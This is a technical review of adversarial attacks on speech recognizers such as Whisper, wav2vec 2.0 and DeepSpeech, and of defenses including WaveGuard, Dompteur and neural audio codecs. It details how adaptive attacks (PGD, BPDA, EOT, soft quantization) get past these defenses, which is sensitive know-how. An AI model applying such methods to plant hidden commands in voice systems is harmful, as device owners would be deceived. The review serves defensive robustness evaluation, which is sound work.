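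| wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese | 41.9% → 61.6% | 32.7% → 69.8% | 32.7% → 61.0% |

Transferred attacks gave the wrong ranking of models as well as the wrong error sizes, so choosing a model by its transfer results would have meant picking the one most vulnerable to white-box attacks. Base-model training had the lowest WER in every row under transferred attacks, tied once with TransferBreaker, and the highest in every row under white-box attacks.

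*Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (2022) put a denoiser in front of a recognizer and trained the denoiser on precomputed perturbations. The denoiser failed against adaptive white-box attacks. Adversarially fine-tuning it while it was connected to the recognizer worked better. With the recognizer's weights frozen, this lowered the WER under 500-step PGD by an average of 45 points.

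The perturbations in the white-box tests were small. Nafez and colleagues set the bound for each recording from its loudness, at an SNR of 27 dB:

$$\epsilon = \text{RMS}(x) \times 10^{-27/20} \approx 0.045 \times \text{RMS}(x)$$

For speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.05, that is about 0.0022, a ninth of the 0.02 that Liao and colleagues allowed PGD. Even so, the white-box attack caused a WER of at least 54% on every adversarially trained model, compared with less than 10% for the larger transferred perturbations in the June study. The languages, model sizes and training differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of any single factor. But it makes it unlikely that the CE-AT model would stay near 8.69% under a direct attack with $\epsilon = 0.02$.

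Adversarial training did help, but the transcripts were still useless for most purposes. An ordinarily fine-tuned Polish Whisper-medium had a WER of 86.7% under transferred perturbations, so a good white-box attack on it should cause a WER at least that high. With standard adversarial training, the WER under white-box attack was 57.0%, or 57 errors per 100 words.

Ordinary fine-tuning gave little protection. Across four recognizers and three languages, transferred perturbations raised the average WER of fine-tuned models from 16.4% to 92.6%. Even fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech left WER under attack at about 82%. This suggests that retraining alone would not have cut the WER of the June study's trained models as much under transferred PGD, which is some evidence in their favor.

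Whisper's mistakes under attack can be hard to notice. In one case, the speaker said in Portuguese that the train had arrived ten minutes late, and Whisper output a credit for volunteer subtitlers and a thank-you message for watching. When the audio gives the decoder too little information, it produces fluent text that is common in its training data. wav2vec 2.0 usually produces word fragments instead, which are easier to recognize as errors.

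### What an attacker learns by copying the training

A black-box attacker doesn't have to stop at the public model. Anyone who knows the training procedure can train a copy and compute perturbations on that. Nafez and colleagues tested this with copies trained on audiobooks instead of the volunteer recordings used for the target. For the Polish Whisper-medium with TransferBreaker, the results were:

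| Model on which the attacker computes the perturbation | WER of the target |
|---|---|
| Public base model | 24.2% |
| Copy trained on other data | 44.1% |
| Copy trained on the same data, with a different random seed | 48.6% |
| The target itself | 57.5% |

Against base-model training, the attack built on a copy trained on other data raised the WER from 22.4% to 57.6%. The low transfer figure is therefore not a valid estimate of security, even if the company's weights never leak, because it holds only for attackers who ignore the defense.

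Even attacks transferred from the best copy fell 9 points short of the direct attack. The two models had partly different weaknesses despite sharing the same design, data and training procedure, so a tester who has the target's weights should use them to attack it directly.

The white-box figures are probably too low as well. The attack took 50 steps, with momentum and a step size that halved whenever progress stalled. Nafez and colleagues compared it with seven other attacks, but only when transferring attacks from the base model. There, 1,000 steps of PGD raised the Portuguese Whisper-medium's WER from 21.7% to 25.3%, and randomly transforming the audio at each step also made the attack somewhat stronger on all three recognizers tested. Running the same checks on the white-box attack would show how far it was from converging. The paper also has no error bars, so half-point white-box differences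 between standard adversarial training and TransferBreaker can't be distinguished from noise.

### The test still missing for Whisper-small

No one appears to have published a white-box waveform attack on the four Whisper-small models or on an adversarially trained version of HuBERT, another widely used speech encoder. A simple experiment for Whisper-small would be to use each trained model's weights to compute separate PGD attacks on the same 999 recordings, at several bounds including the one used in training.

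If a direct attack did less damage than the transferred VMI-FGSM attacks with the same budget, the tester should suspect gradient masking or a poor attack. It would also be sensible to keep the worst transcript that any of the attacks produced for each recording.

More than one loss is worth trying. On the undefended Whisper-large, with $\epsilon = 0.002$, Gao and colleagues got a WER of 33.33% with PGD and 53.72% with MORE, their own attack. MORE first lowers the probability of the correct words, then discourages Whisper from ending the transcript and rewards repetition. Whisper's transcripts under MORE averaged 301 tokens, up from 22 on clean speech. The extra length can't explain the higher WER, because they cut every transcript to the correct length for scoring. PGD evidently missed many harmful perturbations within the same budget, so a tester who used it alone would have overestimated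 Whisper-large's robustness.

Testing the models would take little compute. The new feature attack took about 10 seconds per recording on one graphics card, or 2.8 hours for all 999 recordings. A waveform attack with the same number of steps doesn't use the feature encoder or the vocoder, so testing all four models once should take less than half a day.

### Changing the features instead of the samples

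The new attack from Liao and colleagues starts from a different representation of the speech. A pretrained encoder, $E$, turns the recording into a sequence of vectors that describe its sounds. The attack changes those vectors slightly, and a vocoder, $V$, which is a network that generates audio from such vectors, produces a new waveform:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = V(E(x) + \delta), \qquad \|\delta\| \le 0.1\,\|E(x)\|$$

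The attack can change the features by at most a tenth of their size. It lowers Whisper-small's probability of the correct transcript, with a penalty for jittery features and extra high-frequency noise.

A feature budget of 0.1 places no limit on how far each audio sample can move. A vocoder tries to produce speech that sounds right, and it can do that without matching the original samples. Take a 1,000 Hz tone with an amplitude of 0.1, and delay it by one sample, or a sixteenth of a millisecond. Nobody could hear the delay, but some samples change by

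$$2 \times 0.1 \times \sin(\pi/16) \approx 0.039$$

This is nearly twice the bound of 0.02, so resynthesized speech will almost always exceed that waveform budget, even if it sounds the same.

The 71.26% therefore shows that the CE-AT model's training left a large class of changes uncovered, but it does not refute an L-infinity claim about the model, just as Kenansville did not refute the one about AudioNet. Liao and colleagues' evidence supports their conclusion that tests with added waveform noise can overestimate a recognizer's security. They also suggest that existing defenses deal well with waveform attacks, but their transferred attacks could not establish this.

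When a transferred attack fails, a better one may still exist. The new attack was also transferred, but it made the trained model produce the wrong words, and an attacker with the model's weights could do at least as well. On the same audio, undefended recognizers with other architectures also had high WERs, 39.80% for a HuBERT model and 42.12% for wav2vec 2.0. In Olivier and Raj's tests, PGD perturbations had reached only 14.13% across architectures. Liao and colleagues argue that changes to speech features transfer better because different recognizers rely on similar features.

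One of their results suggests the attack can be improved. When they removed the penalties for jitter and noise, the WER went down. Removing a restriction should never make the best possible attack weaker, so the search probably had not converged after 50 steps. The penalties may have helped by steering a short search toward features that the vocoder handles well.

### Did the words survive?

A high WER counts against a recognizer only if people can still understand the recording. Liao and colleagues asked ten volunteers to transcribe the attacked speech, and the volunteers' WER was 5.47%, close to Whisper's 4.75% on clean speech. The volunteers also judged 86% of clean and attacked pairs to be indistinguishable and found no noticeable distortion in 92% of the attacked recordings they heard alone. The study was small and gives no human WER for the clean recordings, but it is good evidence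 that people could still understand the attacked speech.

The vocoder might cause errors by itself, but Liao and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which is to resynthesize clean speech with $\delta = 0$. The closest result comes from removing the attack term from the loss, so that only the penalties shape the sound. The WER was then 6.6%, so resynthesis probably adds only about two points on the original model. They did not repeat this on the adversarially trained models, which might be more sensitive to synthetic speech. It would be surprising if vocoder errors explained much of a 71% WER, but running clean resynthesized speech through all four models would settle the question in minutes.

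They did include the equivalent control in a small test with a loudspeaker and smartphones. After being played aloud and recorded again, clean speech had a WER of 7.45% and attacked speech had a WER of 78.23%. Both went through the same equipment and room, so the playback can't account for the difference.

### Training on changes outside the waveform budget

Developers could respond by adding resynthesized speech to the training data. Jayawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Fine-Tuning of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems against Signal Processing Attacks*, did something similar for attacks that remove or clip frequency components. They retrained only the two convolutional layers of Whisper's encoder. If $f$ is the original encoder, $f'$ the retrained one, $x$ a clean recording and $x'$ its attacked version, the loss is

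$$\|f'(x') - f(x)\|_2 + \|f'(x) - f(x)\|_2$$

The left-hand term trains the encoder to represent attacked speech as if it were clean, much like the penalty in TransferBreaker. The other term keeps the encoder's representation of clean speech from changing.

This recipe could use vocoder output as $x'$, but training on an attack does not guarantee that the model will resist it. Chen and colleagues trained a speaker recognizer on recordings altered by the Kenansville attack, and this did not make it more resistant. A test of the retrained model would have to compute new feature perturbations against it, because success on the old ones would only show that it had learned to handle that particular audio.

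Jayawardena and colleagues' system also has a weak point that an adaptive attack should target. To protect accuracy on normal speech, a separate detector checks whether each recording has been attacked and sends the ones it considers clean to the original, undefended Whisper. An attacker who knows this would look for audio that passes the detector and fools the original model, bypassing the retrained encoder.

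## Defenses that keep only what people can hear

Liao and colleagues' volunteers rarely noticed anything wrong with the attacked speech. Two defenses published in 2021 were designed to prevent attacks that are this hard to notice. Their designers accept that an attacker who knows the defense can still succeed, but claim that the attack will need a perturbation people can hear.

Researchers test such a claim by searching for the quietest perturbation that works, but the search gives only an upper limit on how loud an attack has to be.

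### A detector that transcribes everything twice

*WaveGuard* describes a detector that transcribes each recording before and after a transformation $g$ and reports an attack if the transcripts differ too much. The idea is that computed perturbations are fragile, so a transformation that leaves clean speech understandable will usually destroy them. The detector measures the difference by character error rate (CER), the number of single-character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one.

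The paper tests five transformations:

- **Filtering** turns down frequencies far above or below the center of the recording's spectrum.
- **Quantization** rounds every sample to 6 bits.
- **Downsampling** reduces the recording to 6,000 samples per second and interpolates back to 16,000.
- **Mel inversion** reduces the recording to 80 mel bands, discards the phase (the timing of each wave within its cycle), and estimates a new waveform from what is left.
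- **Linear prediction** describes each short window of speech by 20 numbers that model the vocal tract, then uses them to shape random noise into speech.

Detection scores are areas under the curve (AUC), which give the chance that a random attacked recording shows a bigger difference between its transcripts than a random clean one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Every transformation scored 0.99 or 1.00 against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which was not designed to evade the detector. The scores were 0.91 to 0.97 against a single untargeted perturbation added to every recording.

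### Fooling both transcripts at once

The adaptive attacker wants DeepSpeech to return a chosen sentence $\tau$ both with and without the transformation. The attack therefore has two transcript losses:

$$\min_\delta\; c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + c_1\,\ell(x+\delta,\tau) + c_2\,\ell(g(x+\delta),\tau) \quad \text{subject to } |\delta_i| < \epsilon$$

Here $\ell$ is the CTC loss that Carlini and Wagner used. *WaveGuard* weighted the two losses equally and dropped the penalty on the perturbation's overall size. Its attack ran for 5,000 steps per recording and tightened the bound by a fifth whenever both transcripts matched the target exactly.

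The gradient of the second loss has to pass through $g$. Treating $g$ as the identity, the simplest form of BPDA, worked for filtering and quantization. It produced needlessly loud perturbations for downsampling and failed for mel inversion and linear prediction.

Linear prediction shows why. Its model of each sample is

$$x(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} a_k\, x(n-k) + e(n)$$

The defense keeps the weights $a_k$ and replaces the remainder $e(n)$ with random noise. The output has roughly the right vowels and consonants, but its individual samples are almost unrelated to the original ones. A gradient calculated for output sample 500 therefore gives very little information about which way to move input sample 500. Mel inversion has a similar problem because it generates a new phase.

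With the identity gradient, the detector caught every attack on linear prediction, even when the perturbation peaked 2.1 dB above the speech. The attack also failed on the untransformed audio, where the average CER between DeepSpeech's transcript and the target was 0.34. DeepSpeech is easy to fool without a defense, so the bad gradient from the second loss was evidently preventing the attack from optimizing the first.

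The designers then wrote differentiable versions of these transformations. For linear prediction, the weights come from a least-squares fit,

$$a = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where $y$ holds the samples in a window and each row of $X$ holds the 20 samples before one of them. This formula has a derivative wherever the inverse exists, so the attack can work out how changing a sample changes the weights and how the weights change the output. For mel inversion, they used a phase-estimation method called Griffin-Lim, which repeatedly converts between waveform and spectrogram in differentiable steps. They also rewrote downsampling. In every case the attack used the real defense going forwards and the rewritten version only for gradients.

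The random noise in linear prediction was fixed, so the attacker knew it in advance. A detector that drew fresh noise for each recording would need a separate test with expectation over transformation (EOT).

### How loud the attack had to be

The adaptive test used the first 100 recordings in the test set of Common Voice, a public collection of volunteer speech. Amplitudes are the mean peak of the perturbation, in 16-bit units. The match columns show how often DeepSpeech returned exactly the target sentence.

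| Transformation | Starting bound | Mean amplitude | Relative to speech | Match, original audio | Match, transformed audio | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | 100% | n/a | n/a |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 91% | 72% | 0.45 |
| Quantization | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 100% | 81% | 0.11 |
| Downsampling | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 100% | 78% | 0.31 |
| Linear prediction | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 43% | 0% | 0.94 |
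| Linear prediction | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 72% | 0% | 0.77 |
| Linear prediction | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 100% | 73% | 0.21 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 34% | 0% | 0.97 |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 53% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 100% | 31% | 0.48 |

The paper counts a transformation as broken when the AUC is 0.5 or lower. By that standard, filtering barely raised the amplitude an attacker needs, while linear prediction and mel inversion multiplied it by about 27 and 30. (The paper's text gives an amplitude of 2,479 for mel inversion, which differs slightly from its table.) An AUC well below 0.5, such as 0.11 for quantization, means the attacked recordings were transcribed more consistently than clean speech.

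A transfer test would have made the defenses look much stronger. When the designers computed perturbations on undefended DeepSpeech and scaled them up to an amplitude of 8,000, both linear prediction and mel inversion still had an AUC of 0.99.

The figures of 2,167 and 2,461 are probably too high, because the attack counted as a success only if both transcripts matched the target exactly, which is stricter than evading the detector requires. The detector using linear prediction allows a CER of up to 0.38 between the two transcripts.

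At its fixed threshold, the linear-prediction detector was 100% accurate against Carlini and Wagner's attack, so it raised no false alarms on the 100 clean recordings. Against the adaptive attack with a bound of 1,000, which is less than half the reported breaking amplitude, its accuracy was 72.5%, or 145 correct decisions out of 200. If 100 of those were for the clean recordings, it caught only 45 of the 100 attacked ones. DeepSpeech transcribed 72 of the attacked recordings exactly as the attacker wanted, so at least 27 of those 72 must have passed the detector.

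The attack could also be improved. It used only three starting bounds and the CTC loss, although Carlini and Wagner had found quieter perturbations with their second loss. It also minimized the peak amplitude, which is only a rough guide to what people hear. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues had already used a model of hearing to hide perturbations beneath louder sounds. Combining their method with the two transcript losses, or asking people to listen to the results, would test the audibility claim more directly.

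### Small changes of meaning

The four target phrases in the test were unrelated to what the speakers had said, but an attacker may need to change only one word. For example, someone might say "turn the heating off" while a perturbation makes the recognizer write "turn the heating on". Even if the transformation removes the perturbation and restores "off", the two transcripts differ by only two edits over 20 characters, a CER of 0.10. The detector's thresholds for DeepSpeech range from 0.32 to 0.48, so the detector would miss this attack with any of the five transformations.

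This attacker can ignore the second loss and should need no more amplitude than it takes to fool an undefended recognizer. The attack would be simple to test, but *WaveGuard* does not test it. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these attacks but also raise more false alarms, since transformations also change a few letters in the transcripts of clean speech.

### Audio CAPTCHAs and the empty transcript

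In *Attacks as Defenses* (2023), Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues reported breaking WaveGuard with a 99% success rate. They were designing audio CAPTCHAs, the spoken puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and wanted recordings that people could understand but speech recognizers could not. Their method, Yeehaw Junction, removes weak frequencies, cuts the strongest ones to a common level and adds random noise.

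They tested all five transformations on 1,000 recordings of single words, letters and digits. For each one, they adjusted the distortion until a recognizer protected by WaveGuard returned no text at all. They counted any returned text as a success for WaveGuard, even the wrong word.

| Transformation | Recordings that returned any text |
|---|---|
| Quantization | 17.1% |
| Filtering | 1.0% |
| Mel inversion | 0.4% |
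| Downsampling | 0.2% |
| Linear prediction | 0.1% |

The 99% therefore holds for four of the transformations, but for quantization the success rate on single recordings was 82.9%. The paper's figure of more than 99.99% is for a six-character CAPTCHA. A bot would have to get text from all six characters, and the probability of that is $0.171^6$, or about 0.000025, assuming the six results are independent. The paper's table gives $2.5 \times 10^{-10}$, which is too small by a factor of 100,000.

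Quantization was the best transformation here, though it was among the weakest in the targeted test. The rounding may help by adding a little noise. Abdullah and colleagues found that added noise undoes much of the Kenansville attack, which also works by emptying weak frequency bands.

These results do not refute the claim about targeted attacks. Getting a recognizer to return nothing is much easier than getting it to return a particular sentence twice. The attacker also gains much less, because a voice assistant that receives no text only ignores its owner, when it might otherwise have carried out the attacker's command. The CAPTCHA test also had no limit on loudness. Its designers listened to the recordings to check that people could understand them, not that the changes were unnoticeable. In their separate study with 201 participants, people averaged 1.21 word errors on Yeehaw Junction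 phrases of three or four words. That was fewer than the 1.50 for Google's reCAPTCHA, but such audio would hardly pass for clean speech.

The experiment also did not measure detection. Abdullah and colleagues describe WaveGuard's goal as restoring the original transcript, whereas *WaveGuard* describes its framework as a way to detect attacks by comparing transcripts. A detector that only looks for disagreement would accept a recording whose two transcripts were both empty, because they match. (The paper's formula gives these transcripts a CER of zero divided by zero, which an implementation would have to handle separately.) A developer could easily add a rule for recordings that contain speech but produce no text.

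The result narrows *WaveGuard*'s claim that its best transformations are robust to an adaptive attacker with complete knowledge. The paper ran adaptive tests only for targeted attacks, and an attacker who just wants the recognizer to fail can beat all five transformations.

Wu and Rajan (2021), in *Catch Me If You Can*, had already found signs of this with much subtler changes. They altered only the parts of a recording that louder sounds should mask, either raising them to the limit of audibility or deleting them. Their attacks caused at least one transcription error in DeepSpeech 84% to 90% of the time. WaveGuard's AUC for detecting them was between 0.52 and 0.56, even though the attacks used no knowledge of the detector.

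This is weaker evidence than it looks. In the same test, WaveGuard's AUC against Carlini and Wagner's attack was only 0.67, while the original paper reported about 1.00. The two set-ups evidently differed, and the detector may have performed worse than it can. Someone with the original code could settle this by running both attacks at the published thresholds.

### Training a recognizer to ignore inaudible sound

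The other defense changes the recognizer itself. *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) removes sounds inaudible to people from the training data and from every recording the system receives. The researchers built the system on Kaldi, a widely used speech recognition toolkit, and trained it on about 81 hours of people reading from the Wall Street Journal.

Their filter relies on masking, the effect by which a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in pitch or time. For each frame $n$ and frequency $k$, a model of hearing gives a threshold $H(n,k)$, and the filter keeps or removes the sound there according to its level $S(n,k)$:

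$$M(n,k) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S(n,k) \le H(n,k) + \Phi \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The margin $\Phi$, in decibels, controls how much the filter removes. At $\Phi = 0$ it removes only sounds below the model's estimate of the hearing threshold. At $\Phi = 12$ it also removes sounds up to 12 dB above that threshold, many of which people can hear. A second filter removes everything below 200 Hz or above 7,000 Hz.

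Ordinary recognizers use inaudible sound. When Eisenhofer and colleagues gave filtered recordings to a standard Kaldi model, its WER rose from 5.90% to 8.74%. The retrained model had a WER of 6.10% on filtered recordings and 6.33% on unfiltered ones, so it had mostly learned to recognize speech without the inaudible sound.

### The attack through the filter

The adaptive attack on Dompteur builds on Schönherr and colleagues' attack, which can hide its perturbation below the hearing threshold. The original attack never succeeded against Dompteur with hiding switched on, because Dompteur removes the inaudible parts of the audio that contain the perturbation. The adaptive version turns off hiding and passes the gradient through both of Dompteur's filters.

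The attacker had the model's weights and no limit on how loud the added noise could be. The test used 50 recordings of about five seconds each and one four-word target sentence, and each attack ran for up to 2,000 steps. The attacker tried four learning rates, which control the step size, and the table uses the least noisy success for each recording.

| System | Clean WER | Successful attacks | Mean segmental SNR |
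|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack with hiding | 5.90% | 37 of 50 | 8.71 dB |
| Kaldi, attack without hiding | 5.90% | 50 of 50 | 5.80 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi = 0$ | 6.10% | 50 of 50 | 3.36 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi = 3$ | 6.13% | 50 of 50 | 0.85 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi = 6$ | 6.45% | 46 of 50 | −4.71 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi = 9$ | 6.68% | 27 of 50 | −7.14 dB |
| Dompteur, $\Phi = 12$ | 7.37% | 2 of 50 | −15.62 dB |
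| Dompteur, $\Phi = 14$ | 7.83% | 0 of 50 | n/a |

Segmental SNR is the average of the SNRs, in decibels, of successive 16-millisecond segments. Pauses count as much as loud vowels, so the result can be much lower than the ordinary SNR. For example, if two segments have speech powers of 100 and 0.01 and the perturbation has a power of 1 in both, their SNRs are 20 dB and −20 dB, which average to 0 dB. The ordinary SNR of the two segments together is 17 dB. The figures in the table are therefore not comparable with the SNRs reported for other defenses.

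Eisenhofer and colleagues' headline result is that Dompteur forces the attacker to add 24.33 dB more noise. This is the difference between 8.71 dB for the hidden attack on Kaldi and −15.62 dB for Dompteur at $\Phi = 12$, but the second number is an average of only two successful attacks. The result at $\Phi = 6$ is much better supported, with 46 successes, and the perturbation was 13.4 dB louder than in the hidden attack on Kaldi and 10.5 dB louder than in the attack without hiding.

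At $\Phi = 0$, where the filter removes only inaudible sound, every attack succeeded and the perturbation was just 2.4 dB louder than for the attack on Kaldi without hiding. Most of Dompteur's apparent benefit thus comes from also removing sounds that people can hear, which increases errors on clean speech. Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend a margin $\Phi$ of at least 12 dB, which raises the clean WER by 1.82 points compared with using only the 200 to 7,000 Hz filter.

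The type of recording matters too. With $\Phi = 6$ and music instead of speech, 45 of 50 attacks succeeded at an average segmental SNR of 16.03 dB. Eisenhofer and colleagues say the absolute amount of noise was similar to that in the speech recordings, but music has a wider range of loudness.

### Why zero successes cannot be right

The attacker had no limit on loudness, so the result of 0 out of 50 at $\Phi = 14$ means the search failed. Athalye and colleagues list this kind of failure as a symptom of gradient masking.

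The likely cause is how the attack handles the filter. The attack multiplies the gradient by the same mask $M$ as the sound, so every component that the filter removes gets a gradient of zero. Suppose a component has a level of 38 dB, the hearing threshold is 40 dB and $\Phi$ is 12. The recognizer receives this component only if the attack raises it by more than 14 dB, and until then its gradient stays at zero. With $\Phi = 0$ the gap is only 2 dB. The success rate therefore falls both because a larger margin removes more of the perturbation and because it leaves the attack with fewer useful gradients.

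The results at different learning rates fit this explanation. On Kaldi without hiding, the attack succeeded on at least 49 of 50 recordings at every learning rate. On Dompteur at $\Phi = 6$, it succeeded on 10 with the smallest learning rate and 43 with the largest, perhaps because bigger steps can jump over the flat regions. Eisenhofer and colleagues say that small learning rates get stuck more often in local optima. They also say the attack had converged by 2,000 steps, but a stuck attack also levels off.

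A better attack would use BPDA to let some gradient through for the removed components. Another option is to start with a recording that already works, such as the target sentence played loudly over the original speech, and gradually make the target sentence quieter. This would succeed on nearly every recording and give a more reliable estimate of the noise needed at $\Phi = 12$ and above. I expect the attack would still need more noise than it does against Kaldi, because the noise needed rose steadily between $\Phi = 0$ and $\Phi = 6$, where nearly all the attacks worked.

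### What listeners noticed

Eisenhofer and colleagues also asked 355 people to rate the sound quality of attacked recordings from 0 to 100. Each person heard six sets, two each of speech, music and birdsong. Each set contained the clean original, an attack on Kaldi that used hiding, attacks on Dompteur at margins of 0, 6 and 12 dB, and a deliberately noisier version called the anchor. The researchers excluded anyone who could not tell the anchor from the original.

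The version people heard explained about 82% of the variation in ratings for speech, 76% for music and 69% for birdsong. Ratings fell as the perturbations became louder, which supports the claim that people can hear the difference. But the statistical tests covered all six versions together, including the clean original and the anchor, which were certain to get very different ratings. Comparing the Kaldi and Dompteur attacks directly would have been a better test of the defense.

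The participants could also compare every attacked recording with the original. Someone whose smart speaker picks up a noisy clip from a television has no original and may mistake the perturbation for poor reception. It would be more realistic to play single recordings to people who were not expecting an attack, then ask whether anything seemed wrong and what words they heard. Ideally for Dompteur, they would hear the attacker's sentence. Eisenhofer and colleagues call this the long-term goal and do not claim to have reached it.

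Nobody appears to have published an independent re-test of Dompteur, although its code and trained models are public. Testing it with Wu and Rajan's perturbations would be a useful first check, because they change only masked sound and the filter should remove nearly all of them. If they still caused many errors, the filter's model of hearing would be incomplete. The adaptive attack with a repaired gradient is the more important experiment.

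## Neural audio codecs placed before a speech recognizer

A neural audio codec compresses sound with a trained network, whereas MP3 uses fixed rules. Prescott and colleagues used three such codecs as defenses, compressing and decompressing each recording before it reached the recognizer. Like Dompteur's filter, the compression gives an attacker gradients of zero. The researchers tried two ways around this, and the second showed that their conclusion from the first was wrong.

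### Residual vector quantization

A codec's encoder $E$ turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors, 75 per second in Meta's EnCodec. A quantizer replaces each vector with codewords, which are entries from fixed lists called codebooks. A number called a token identifies each chosen codeword. Only the tokens need to be stored or sent, and a decoder $G$ turns them back into sound.

Residual vector quantization (RVQ) uses several codebooks in turn, each correcting the error that the previous ones left. Starting from $r_0 = E(x)$, codebook $k$ picks its nearest codeword and passes on the remainder:

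$$q_k = \arg\min_{c \in \mathcal{C}_k} \|r_{k-1} - c\|, \qquad r_k = r_{k-1} - q_k$$

After $N$ codebooks, the output is $G(q_1 + \dots + q_N)$. In an invented example with single numbers instead of vectors, the encoder outputs 0.83:

| Codebook | Codewords | Value to match | Chosen codeword | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0.83 | 1 | −0.17 |
| 2 | −0.25, 0, 0.25 | −0.17 | −0.25 | 0.08 |
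| 3 | −0.06, 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The decoder receives 1 − 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.81. Any encoder output between 0.75 and 0.875 gives the same number because it leads to the same three codewords, so the slope is zero throughout that range. Just above 0.875, the second codeword switches to 0 and the third to −0.06, so the decoder's input jumps to 0.94. Real codecs have the same flat regions and jumps in many dimensions, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, as it is for rounding.

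The number of codebooks sets the level of detail. Each EnCodec codebook has 1,024 codewords, so each token takes 10 bits. At 75 vectors per second, six codebooks produce 4.5 kbps.

### An apparent best depth

The case for using codecs as a defense is that the early codebooks capture most of the speech, while a small perturbation mostly affects the fine detail in the later ones. Dropping the later codebooks should remove the perturbation and keep the words.

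Prescott and colleagues placed EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, all as published, in front of the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. They ran PGD, which did not account for the codec, on 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings and adaptive attacks on 500, with 100 steps for each attack. Under PGD, WER was high with two codebooks, because using so few damages the speech itself. It was lowest with about four to eight codebooks and often rose again with more.

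They also measured how many tokens the perturbation changed. This is useful because the recognizer receives only audio decoded from the tokens, so an attack that changes none of them cannot affect the transcript. Token changes and added errors rose together, with rank correlations above 0.7 for every pairing of codec and recognizer. But changing tokens is not enough for a successful attack, since WER rose little until 80% to 90% of the tokens had changed.

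### An adaptive attack that did worse

The adaptive attack combined BPDA and EOT. BPDA replaced the whole codec with the identity in the backward pass, and EOT used eight copies of the recording, each with a little random noise added.

With EnCodec and Whisper, PGD produced a WER of 10.53% at $\epsilon = 0.001$, while the adaptive attack produced only 7.10% at $\epsilon = 0.005$. The adaptive attacker knew about the codec and had five times the perturbation budget, so it could have matched PGD by reusing PGD's perturbations. The adaptive attack must therefore have missed more effective perturbations within its budget.

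The same thing happened at equal budgets. The table gives WER at $\epsilon = 0.01$. The PGD figures come from the first version of the study and the adaptive figures from the revision.

| Defense | Whisper, PGD | Whisper, BPDA and EOT | wav2vec 2.0, PGD | wav2vec 2.0, BPDA and EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 29.50% | 104.69% | 23.30% | 24.15% |
| Opus | 40.47% | 32.57% | 38.77% | 29.94% |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 38.96% | 11.15% | 11.68% | 10.01% |
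| DAC, 6 codebooks | 26.91% | 8.70% | 10.84% | 7.76% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 32.06% | 10.77% | 10.21% | 7.81% |

(Mimi produces far fewer vectors per second, so its 32 codebooks need only 4.4 kbps. The first version lists MP3 at 4.5 kbps and the revision at 8 kbps.)

With Whisper, accounting for the neural codec in the attack cut the word error rate (WER) by about two-thirds. Using the identity function as a stand-in did work for MP3 with Whisper, raising WER above 100%. Under this attack, neural codecs would look about ten times better than MP3, but much of that difference arises because the attack worked on MP3 and failed on the codecs.

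The first version, *Trade-offs Between Capacity and Robustness in Neural Audio Codecs*, had made that comparison and concluded that the codecs' advantage persisted under adaptive attacks. Its results gave reason to doubt this, because EnCodec with Whisper had a WER of 38.96% under PGD at $\epsilon = 0.01$ but only 24.66% under the adaptive attack at $\epsilon = 0.02$, even though $\epsilon$ was twice as large.

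The usual convergence checks did not reveal the problem. Varying the number of draws from one to eight, the amount of noise, and the number of steps up to 500 changed WER by less than 2%. More draws had improved Chen and colleagues' attack on FeCo because its gradient was noisy, but here the gradient had a consistent error, which averaging does not remove. The likely cause is the same one that made the identity fail on WaveGuard's linear prediction, since a codec's decoder also generates a new waveform.

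Another weakness of the wav2vec 2.0 columns is that PGD was probably far from full strength on that model even without the codec. With no defense, PGD at this budget gave wav2vec 2.0 a WER of only 23.23%, compared with 82.06% for Whisper. Olivier and Raj had reached 96.4% on a recognizer built from a wav2vec 2.0 encoder at 20 dB, which is roughly what $\epsilon = 0.01$ gives for speech with a peak of 1 and a root-mean-square level of 0.1.

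### A soft choice between codewords

The encoder and decoder are ordinary networks with usable gradients. Only the choice of codeword needs a stand-in. In the revision, Prescott and colleagues added an attack called SoftVQ-PGD, which replaces that choice with a weighted average of all the codewords in a codebook. A standard way to set the weights is

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\|r - c_j\|^2/\tau)}{\sum_l \exp(-\|r - c_l\|^2/\tau)}, \qquad \tilde{q} = \sum_j w_j c_j$$

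Here $r$ is the value to match, $c_j$ is the $j$-th codeword, and $\tau$ is the temperature. Codewords nearer to $r$ get more weight, and lowering the temperature brings $\tilde{q}$ closer to the codeword the quantizer actually selects.

Take two codewords, 0 and 1. The real quantizer returns 0 for any value below 0.5. The soft version returns the following:

| Value to match | Temperature | Soft output | Slope |
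|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 2.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.007 |

The real slope is 0 in all four rows, whereas using the identity would give a slope of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the soft slope is 2.10 close to the boundary and almost 0 far from it, so the gradient is largest where a small change could switch the codeword. At a temperature of 1.0, the slope is useful everywhere, but the output of 0.45 is a poor approximation of the real output, 0. SoftVQ-PGD therefore starts at a temperature of about 1.0 and lowers it to about 0.1 during the attack.

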